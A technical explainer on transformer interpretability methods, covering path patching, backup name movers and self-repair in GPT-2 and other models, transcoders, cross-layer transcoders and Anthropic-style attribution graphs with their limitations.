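- The other heads in the layer read the same vectors and write to the same sum. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so every head has 11 such neighbours.
- The MLP layers after the head receive its output mixed with everything that went around it, so they can also use information that the head never carried.
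- Heads in later layers can go back to the earlier positions and read what this head read, or something it missed.

The head's output can affect the logits directly or through later heads and MLPs. If the scale σ of the final normalisation stays fixed, the direct effect of the head at the last position on the logit of token t is u(t) · head(ℓ, j, n) / σ, where u(t) is the row for t in the matrix that produces the logits. "Direct effect" here means the part of the head's effect that reaches the logits without passing through another component, whereas in the first section it meant the part of the input's effect that bypasses a mediator.

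### Selecting some of a head's outgoing paths

Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced for language models, changes it only for a chosen receiver, such as the logits or the queries of a later head. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on an original and a new input, and store all activations.
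2. Run it on the original input again, with the chosen head set to its value from the new input and every other head fixed at its original value. Record what the receiver would compute.
3. Run it on the original input once more, giving the receiver the recorded value and computing everything after it as usual.

The second step fixes the other heads, so the change can't reach the receiver through them. The MLP layers can still change, so a path that Wang and colleagues call direct may run through MLPs. The formula with u(t) excludes those paths.

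A toy example shows why the distinction matters. Let the input be a number u, let one head write a = u, let a later head write c = u − a, and let the answer be y = a + c. With u = 3, the first head writes 3, the later head writes 0, and the answer is 3. Now replace a with 0, for some receivers or for all of them:

| Which receivers get a = 0 | c | y |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 |
| the answer only | 0 | 0 |
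| the later head only | 3 | 6 |
| both | 3 | 3 |

The last row shows an ordinary ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with an uninformative value. Ablating the first head does not change the final output, although that head supplied the whole answer in the intact run. Path patching separates the two effects that cancel, −3 through the direct path and +3 through the later head.

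The later head can restore the answer only because u reaches it along a bypass path. If a were a complete cut, the later head would receive only the 0. At a partial cut, ablating a component can leave the output unchanged even when that component carried the answer.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

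Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names as the new input for path patching, so that no name was the obvious answer. They then patched the path from each head to the logits at the last position. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, both counted from zero) supported the right name most strongly. On average, these "name movers" gave 59% of their attention to the indirect object. To check what they write, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended to one name only. For the name movers, that name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

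Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The name movers attend to Mary rather than John because of four heads in layers 7 and 8, identified by path patching to the name movers' queries. These four heads attend from the last position to the second "John" and write a signal that reduces the name movers' attention to that name. They depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

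To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues "knocked out" heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. Averaging keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that the head is writing a name, but removes the information about which name it is. When they knocked out every head outside the circuit, 87% of the logit difference remained.

They also knocked out all three name movers at once, in case they had missed other heads with the same function. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching in the damaged model, heads that previously had little direct effect were now supplying the answer. They selected eight of these and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like the original three, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two mainly attend to the subject. One of the two negative name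 movers now lowered the right name less than before, and the other, 10.7, raised it.

The three name movers write more of the answer in the intact model than any other heads, but a researcher who had started with this ablation could have concluded that they hardly matter. The ablation measures how much worse the model does without them while the names are still at the earlier positions and other heads can copy them. In the notation of the first section, it changes s(x) in g(s(x), b(x)), but b(x) can still carry the same information.

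### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would favour networks that develop backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at the last position with that layer's output on other prompts.

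"The Hydra Effect" reports that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause. The expected damage was at least that large, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one. In one example, layer 20 increased its own contribution to the answer when layer 18 was ablated. The name refers to the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

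The compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect removed by the ablation explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. Some of the compensation came from later attention layers writing more. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token and did so less after the ablation. This change in the MLP layers accounted for almost all of the compensation at layer 23.

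A backup head needs a bypass because it has to get the answer from somewhere else, as in the toy network, but reduced suppression does not. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This could happen even if the first component were a complete cut. The ablation would then give the correct total effect, but this would differ from the direct effect, x, which is the amount the component wrote.

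### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers and tested on general text instead of one task. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

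Many heads in Pythia-1B, including heads in the last layer, showed self-repair on average over a million tokens. The amount varied greatly between tokens, from none to more than the head's direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

One mechanism they found is the final normalisation, which divides the residual vector by its size and involves no other head or neuron. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector, so removing it shortens the vector, and the normalisation then scales up what is left. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor shrank in 90.66% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and in 100% when they replaced it with zeros. They estimate that this rescaling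 offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but treat the figure as a rough indication.

Much of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons that suppressed less. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

The negative name movers behave similarly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced the input they receive from the name movers with an input from the sentences with unrelated names. They had attended more to the indirect object than to the other name, but after the replacement the gap was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. These heads suppress a name because earlier heads have already written it, so they have less to suppress without the name movers' original input.

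Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. They start doing so in this task too if given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Apparently they respond to the same cue as the name movers, which usually act first and remove it. The label "backup" therefore describes their behaviour on one kind of sentence.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a common explanation after all. In four models judging whether statements are true, they found one or two neurons responsible for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting this core, they varied its signal in steps. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the neuron's values for a true and a false version of the statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite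 version. Within this range, the contribution E of a later component roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative slope γ means that the component contributes more to the right answer as the core's signal gets weaker. Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components already counteract the core in the intact model, and that an ablation only removes what they were counteracting. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the law, all with negative slopes.

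A straight line is good evidence against a backup that switches on only when something breaks. But the main evidence comes from a single judgement task, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 did not fit the pattern. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. This may be because giving a neuron its opposite value does not necessarily shorten the residual vector. On either account, the effect of ablating a head combines the loss of its output with the response of everything downstream.

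Removing heads one at a time can also miss effects that appear only when several are gone. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose joint removal pushes a model's answers into a chosen class. In the 50 sets with two or more heads, no head did this alone. For 4,484 of the 4,600 heads in all the sets, keeping that head while removing the rest of its set was enough to undo the effect. The second figure is high largely because the search dropped heads from each set until it could drop no more without losing the effect, but both results show that removing a single head reveals little about its role in a group.

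### Are circuits consistent, specific and unique?

If single heads give an incomplete picture, a circuit of many heads and MLP layers might give a better one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether such circuits stay the same from one example of a task to the next, and whether they differ between tasks. It covered six tasks, including addition, science questions and indirect object identification, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the experimenters took the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They obtained the estimates with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated everything with single MLP neurons as the units:

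| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's list that is in the task circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The first two rows are medians. Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent but hardly specific to a task, because ablating a different task's circuit does nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Circuits of neurons are specific to a task but change from example to example.

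The choice of method affects which components are in a circuit more than the choice of task does. For the same task, the two methods found circuits of heads and MLP layers with an average overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether only one set of connections in GPT-2 small can do a given task alone, with every other connection carrying zeros. They searched for such sets, adding a penalty for reusing connections already found. For indirect object identification they obtained two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With either set, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, yet the sets shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of that size would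 share. Twenty searches produced sets with an average accuracy of 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

This is strong evidence against calling any one of these sets "the" circuit for the task. Chen and colleagues also claim that the alternatives, unlike backup heads, are all active in normal operation, but the experiment gives less support for this. A test of this kind replaces b(x) with a constant, and many different choices of s(x) can still produce the right name. The number of such choices depends on how much of the output the circuit must reproduce. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.064 when the circuits only had to get the name right, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens.

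Their smallest circuit suggests another reason for caution. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time with three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which works against the right answer in the intact model. It probably succeeds here because its queries and keys receive no information, so it attends evenly to the whole sentence and lowers a name's score each time the name occurs. John occurs twice and Mary once, so John's score falls more. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, which is not how the full model uses the head.

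The circuit that Wang and colleagues found also leaves out computation that the model can use, even though it reproduces most of the model's normal performance. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and the largest discrepancy was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

### What a summary of one head can explain

A good summary of a head's output can state what the head moved and, using its attention weights, where it came from. For example, a name mover copied "Mary", the second word, to the end of the sentence. One can calculate the head's direct effect on the logits from its output. Ablation measures its marginal effect, which is the difference that removing the head makes when the rest of the network can respond. These are different quantities, so a summary that gives only one should specify which.

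The summary can't explain why the head attended to Mary. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four steering heads in layers 7 and 8 with ones that pointed to the wrong name, the logit difference changed from 3.55 to −3.16. The name movers still copied the name they attended to, which was now John, so the same summary was accurate in both cases even though the model's answer reversed.

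The description also does not predict when the model will fail. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so that both names were repeated, the model preferred John 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. They predicted this weakness from what they knew about the heads that detect repetition. A finer description, such as the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in attention outputs, may reveal more of what a head writes, but it still covers only what passes through that head.

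### All component outputs together

To account for everything that reaches the later blocks, one has to include the outputs of all the components. Expanding the update equations from block ℓ back to the embedding gives

h(ℓ, i) = h(0, i) + Σₖ [ head(k, 1, i) + … + head(k, H, i) + MLP(k, i) ]

with k running from 1 to ℓ. (Any fixed bias terms are constants and carry nothing about the input.) The embedding, the head outputs and the MLP outputs up to block ℓ, at all positions, therefore form a complete cut. They determine the residual stream after block ℓ, and everything later depends on that. After the last block of GPT-2 small, the set has 157 vectors at each position: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

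This set is larger than a complete cut has to be, since the embeddings alone are one. But continuing from the embeddings means running the whole network again, while continuing from the full set means running only the blocks after ℓ. If an experimenter leaves out one head and adds up the rest, the sum will be wrong, and so will the input to every later block.

The later blocks receive only the sum of the separate vectors. If the embedding contributes 1 and two components contribute 5 and −2, the stream holds 4, and it would also hold 4 if the components had contributed 3 and 0. The rest of the network computes the same result in both cases, so the residual stream is the more compact complete cut, with one vector per position instead of 157. But a researcher who wants to know that one component added 5 and another subtracted 2 needs the separate outputs, and has to describe all of them to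 account for everything the later blocks receive.

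## The output of an MLP layer, and replacing every MLP at once

An MLP layer adds one vector to the residual stream at each position. This vector is a partial cut of the network for much the same reasons as a head's output: the skip connection carries the stream past the layer, and later attention layers can fetch information from other positions. Inside the MLP, though, there is no bypass. The layer takes one vector x, the normalised residual vector at its own position, and computes

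a = φ(W_in · x + b_in)

MLP(x) = W_out · a + b_out

Here φ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which acts on each entry separately, and the entries of a are the activations of the layer's neurons. Every path from x to MLP(x) passes through a, so the hidden layer is a complete cut of the MLP taken by itself. (In Llama and many other recent models, the MLP computes two hidden vectors and multiplies them entry by entry before it applies W_out. The product is then the complete cut, and each factor alone is a partial one.)

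A summary of the residual stream describes a state but not how the network reached it. A summary of an MLP's hidden layer can also describe the MLP's computation. Suppose someone finds a more readable hidden layer, with one rule for computing it from x and another for computing the output from it. Because every path from x to MLP(x) passes through the hidden layer, the two rules cover the whole step. A reader can then tell which inputs activate a hidden unit and what that unit adds to the output.

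Individual MLP neurons are hard to describe because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a substitute for the MLP with a hidden layer that is easier to interpret.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a much wider MLP in which only a few hidden units are active at a time. Researchers train it to give the same output as the original MLP for the same input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

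z(x) = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z(x) + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in W_enc, its encoder vector, determines when it becomes active, and its column in W_dec, its decoder vector, is what it writes. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σᵢ |zᵢ(x)|

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP's. The second pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. A sparse autoencoder has almost the same form, but it reconstructs an activation from itself, so it doesn't replace any of the network's computation.

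*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders made for Qwen-3 language models. Each transcoder has 163,840 features and takes the MLP's input after normalisation. The normalised vectors are only a partial cut of the whole network, but they are the MLP's entire input.

In the available comparisons, transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, do no worse than autoencoders, which reconstruct the output from itself. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained both with identical settings on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], and in all six configurations the transcoders reached a similar or slightly better balance of accuracy and sparsity. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from a language model, without knowing which were which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

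The main advantage is that a transcoder's connections can hold for all inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature after an MLP that seems to depend on a feature for Polish surnames before it. Patching on one sentence can confirm the dependence there. It can't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fails to have it, because the original MLP's response to a small change depends on everything else in its input. With transcoders in place, the amount that feature i in an early layer adds directly to the input of feature j in a later layer is

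zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the early feature's decoder vector and eⱼ the later one's encoder vector, if we leave the normalisation aside. Only zᵢ depends on the text. If dᵢ is (2, 1) and eⱼ is (3, −1), their product is 5, so an activation of 0.4 adds 2 and an activation of 1 adds 5, whatever the sentence. The same calculation with token embeddings in place of dᵢ gives the words that directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

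These fixed weights are harder to use in a large transcoder. Millions of features read from and write to one stream, so almost every pair has a nonzero weight, including pairs that are never active on the same text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) lists the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many lead to features with no clear relation to games. The list improved when each connection was weighted by how often its two features are active together.

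A transcoder also doesn't express its input in readable terms. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* that it "sparsifies" only the MLP's hidden layer, leaving the input and output as ordinary dense vectors. Their alternative keeps the original MLP and trains one autoencoder on its input and another on its output, with a penalty that makes each output feature depend on only a few input features. They achieved much sparser connections in trained language models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the method picks up something the models have learned. A transcoder's features also may not differ much from the neurons they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many of them "neurons in disguise" in its subtitle.

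### Features that write to several layers

In the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) for the output of its MLP, the features z(ℓ) and the reconstruction ŷ(ℓ) are

z(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

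ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · z(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · z(ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. All layers train together on the loss

Σℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ · Σℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖w(ℓ, i)‖ · zᵢ(ℓ))

where w(ℓ, i) joins all the decoder vectors of feature i into one long vector, and c is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strongly active costs little more if it becomes stronger. The penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features.

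In a per-layer transcoder, the features at layer ℓ are a complete cut of the substitute for that layer's MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder they are only a partial cut, because features from earlier layers also write directly to ŷ(ℓ). In the original network, earlier layers can affect the MLP's output only through the residual stream at layer ℓ, so a cross-layer transcoder contains arrows that the original computation graph lacks.

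Ameisen and colleagues accept this because it shortens the explanation. When they traced how the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next. Cross-layer transcoders replaced the chain with features in layer 1. For this prompt, the average path from the input tokens to the answer had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another across layers, which the cross-layer graph hid. They note that if this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

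### Paths that touch no MLP

Even the outputs of all MLP layers at every position don't form a complete cut. The last token's embedding can reach the logits through the skip connections alone, and attention heads can carry the embeddings of earlier tokens to the last position along paths that contain no MLP.

The three-token network in the section on the residual stream had no MLPs, yet its output was 10 in run A and 13 in run B, so the entire difference traveled this way. If we added an MLP to each block and held each MLP's output at the same value in both runs, the network's outputs would still differ by 3. Transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs can even perform induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting the word that followed it.

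Adding the embeddings to the MLP outputs makes the set complete, but only trivially, because the embeddings alone determine everything. If we also hold the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed, the computation outside the MLPs becomes linear. Each residual vector is then a fixed weighted sum of embeddings and earlier MLP outputs, plus constants, so we can trace how much each contributed. Ameisen and colleagues base their method on this.

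### The replacement model

They trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

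Replacing y(ℓ) with ŷ(ℓ) at every layer and position gives the "replacement model". Its attention layers run as usual on the altered stream. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude uninteresting tokens, so the figure is not an average over ordinary text. Errors accumulate across layers because each substitute after the first receives a stream that earlier substitutes have already changed.

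This is a splicing test at a partial cut, so the embeddings and attention layers can supply part of the score. Ameisen and colleagues compared the result with per-layer transcoders, which did worse, and with the original MLPs after setting weakly active neurons to zero. These comparisons show which substitute is better, but measuring how much of the 50% the substitute contributes would also require a run in which every MLP output is constant.

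A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining one particular answer. For a fixed prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model" with three further changes:

- Each attention head uses the attention weights from the original model's run on that prompt.
- Each normalisation uses the scale from the same run.
- At every layer and position, they add the difference between the MLP's true output and its reconstruction.

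The result matches every logit of the original exactly. The match is guaranteed by construction, like the perfect recovery after patching a whole layer of TabPFN, so it does not measure the quality of the transcoder. A transcoder that always returned zero would also give an exact match. In the toy network of the first section, m = ReLU(x − 1), r = x + m and y = 2r. Suppose a poor transcoder computes 0.8 · ReLU(x − 1) instead of m. At x = 3 it gives 1.6 instead of 2, so the correction is 0.4, and adding it restores y = 10. At x = 1 the same correction gives r = 1.4 and y = 2.8, although the true output is 2.

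### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph represents the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each position, the corrections, and the logits of likely next tokens. An edge's value is the source's activation times its weight on the target, summed over all routes through skip connections and frozen attention heads. Since these routes are linear, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, apart from constants. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it with per-layer transcoders, calls this a "complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones. The explanation is complete for the model linearised around one input, but it omits influence that runs through changes in attention weights.

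A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate routes for the size of the sum and for its last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for the pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other features give an estimate of around 92 for the sum. The two routes join to give 95. The graph describes a computation in the sense that it predicts what should happen if a step changes. When the experimenters reversed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit route weakened, the size route stayed mostly intact, and the model output 98,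 which has the last digit one would get from adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but the model output 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact digits.

The graph for an invented acronym shows the paths that avoid MLPs. After "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model writes "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying the right letters in the right places. The word features also have direct edges, running only through attention heads and skip connections, to the answer.

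Such graphs may not describe the original model, because a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by different means, so they need to be tested by experiment. Over many pairs of features, the influence that the graph assigned to one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the experimenters made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are much better evidence for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

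### What the error nodes hold

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. Each one holds the original MLP's output at one layer and position minus the transcoder's reconstruction of it. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Its value depends on the input through the original MLP, but the graph omits that dependence because it has no readable description of it. Information can therefore bypass the features by passing through the error nodes.

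Ameisen and colleagues use a "replacement score" to measure the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the input tokens instead of to error nodes. Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its own input from an error node and half from a token embedding. Then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the influence traces back to the input tokens. A second measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit by measuring what share of each important node's immediate inputs does not come from error nodes.

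On one prompt, the cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37, while their completeness scores were 0.80 and 0.78. The scores also depend on how a transcoder distributes its active features over the layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) used 100 prompts to test a design that lets this distribution vary. With a budget of 360 active features per token, this design scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than one that selects features separately in each layer. Neither score includes influence through attention weights, so even a perfect score would leave that part of the computation unexplained.

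Sometimes the errors hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the features behind the refusal back to the words that caused it. Transcoders probably do worst on text this unusual, because it resembles little in the training data.

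### The missing attention computation

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graphs show what information a head moves but not why it attended to a particular position. After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, so it explains the answer only by the word's earlier appearance. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options and omits the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. Their intervention experiments also freeze the attention weights, so they can't reveal the omission.

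In *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe several remedies. One was to train a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate an original layer. Some of the heads were readable, but the team couldn't overcome the difficulties of training the layer. "Multitoken transcoders" worked better. Each of their features reads at one position and writes at another, moving between them along its own mixture of the original heads' attention weights. When each feature could use only one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that several heads often move the same piece of information together, which is another reason for caution about summaries of a single head.

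Jermyn and colleagues also added features from the outputs of attention layers to the attribution graphs. These features showed the layer and position at which attention acted, but they were often easy to guess from the old graph. None of these additions explained the attention weights, since even the multitoken transcoders use the original model's attention weights. To explain them, the team tried to train paired features on queries and keys. The first version did not reproduce the weights accurately with a reasonable number of features, except for a group of about a thousand features that handled induction.

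Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, made more progress a little later. Before a head turns its scores into weights, its score for attending from position i to position k has the form

score(i, k) = h(i)ᵀ · W_QK · h(k)

where W_QK combines the query and key matrices, again ignoring normalisation. If one writes each residual vector as a sum of features plus an error, the score becomes a sum with one term for every pair of a feature at i and a feature at k. The largest terms show what the head was matching. In the "Sally" example, the important heads looked for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the experimenters removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical aunts' names. On the multiple-choice question,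 the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at the right option, and changing such features changed the model's answer.

To connect these scores to an attribution graph, we need to know which heads carried each edge. That is difficult with transcoders, because two features several layers apart can interact through chains of heads. With 12 heads per layer, three layers allow 13³ = 2,197 combinations of heads and skip connections. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the graph's nodes with autoencoder features of the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans a single layer, so it can involve several heads but never a chain of them.

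The other options they tried, including multitoken transcoders, accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graph. A residual-stream autoencoder avoids this because it starts from the true stream at each layer. However, its features describe states, and the MLP between two layers is again the original one. That MLP's response depends on the whole input, so the edges through it may hold only for the prompt at hand. The graph now accounts for attention, but it no longer has the linear steps through MLPs that were the reason for using transcoders.

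The method also explains an attention score rather than the final attention weight, which depends on the scores at all the other positions too. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which breaks the space of queries and keys into a few readable components, still notes a lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a token.

Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave GPT-2 extra training so that it would attend to fewer tokens, then traced ten examples in the original and altered versions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the altered model. Its graphs are easier to read, but they describe the altered model, which may not solve a task the way the original does.

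### Does an attribution graph explain the computation?

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and they apply it to their own graphs as well. They argue that a full explanation of a network should itself be an algorithm that one can run from input to output. An attribution graph can't be run this way without the original model, because it records how strongly one node influenced another on a given input but not the function that connects them.

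Suppose a node has the value a = 3, and the output is either 2a or a²/3. Both functions have a slope of 2 there, so multiplying the value by the slope gives an attribution of 6 in both cases. Setting a to zero lowers the first output by 6 but the second by only 3. Someone who has only the graph can't tell whether the output will fall by 6 or by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a similar problem in attention, where slopes through a head's attention weights tend to underestimate the effect of removing an earlier node when the head already puts almost all its weight on one token.

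The objection applies more to some parts of Anthropic's circuit tracing than to others. The replacement model can run on any prompt without the original MLPs, but on the test prompts its output token matched the original model's only half the time. The local replacement model reproduces the original's output on the prompt it was built for, but only because it takes the attention weights, normalisation scales and errors from a run of the original. Each new prompt therefore requires another run of the model that the method is meant to explain.

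Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that transcoders are the right parts to use. A transcoder has a wider hidden layer than the MLP and often a different nonlinearity, so it can implement functions that the original architecture can't, and it may learn a structure that differs from the MLP's. They instead split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and train the pieces so that, on any input, only a few are needed and the rest can be removed in any combination. Every selection of pieces adds up to weights that the original network could have had, and the same method applies to attention layers.

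Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. An optimiser searching for harmful removals among the supposedly unneeded pieces did moderate damage after 20 steps (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions) and severe damage after 320 steps (40.2), so some of those pieces still matter in combination. The method also does not yet answer the objection. They used attribution graphs to trace how their model chooses pronouns and closes brackets, and they describe the resulting explanations as incomplete for that reason.

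They use the graphs anyway because a graph still gives a basic picture of how information flows during a run, and they point out that cross-layer transcoders have served the same purpose. That is a more modest claim than explaining the computation, and there is evidence for it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, replaced every MLP of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a per-layer transcoder and built a graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they are connected. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one (50 is chance):

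| Task | Attribution graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 76.45 |
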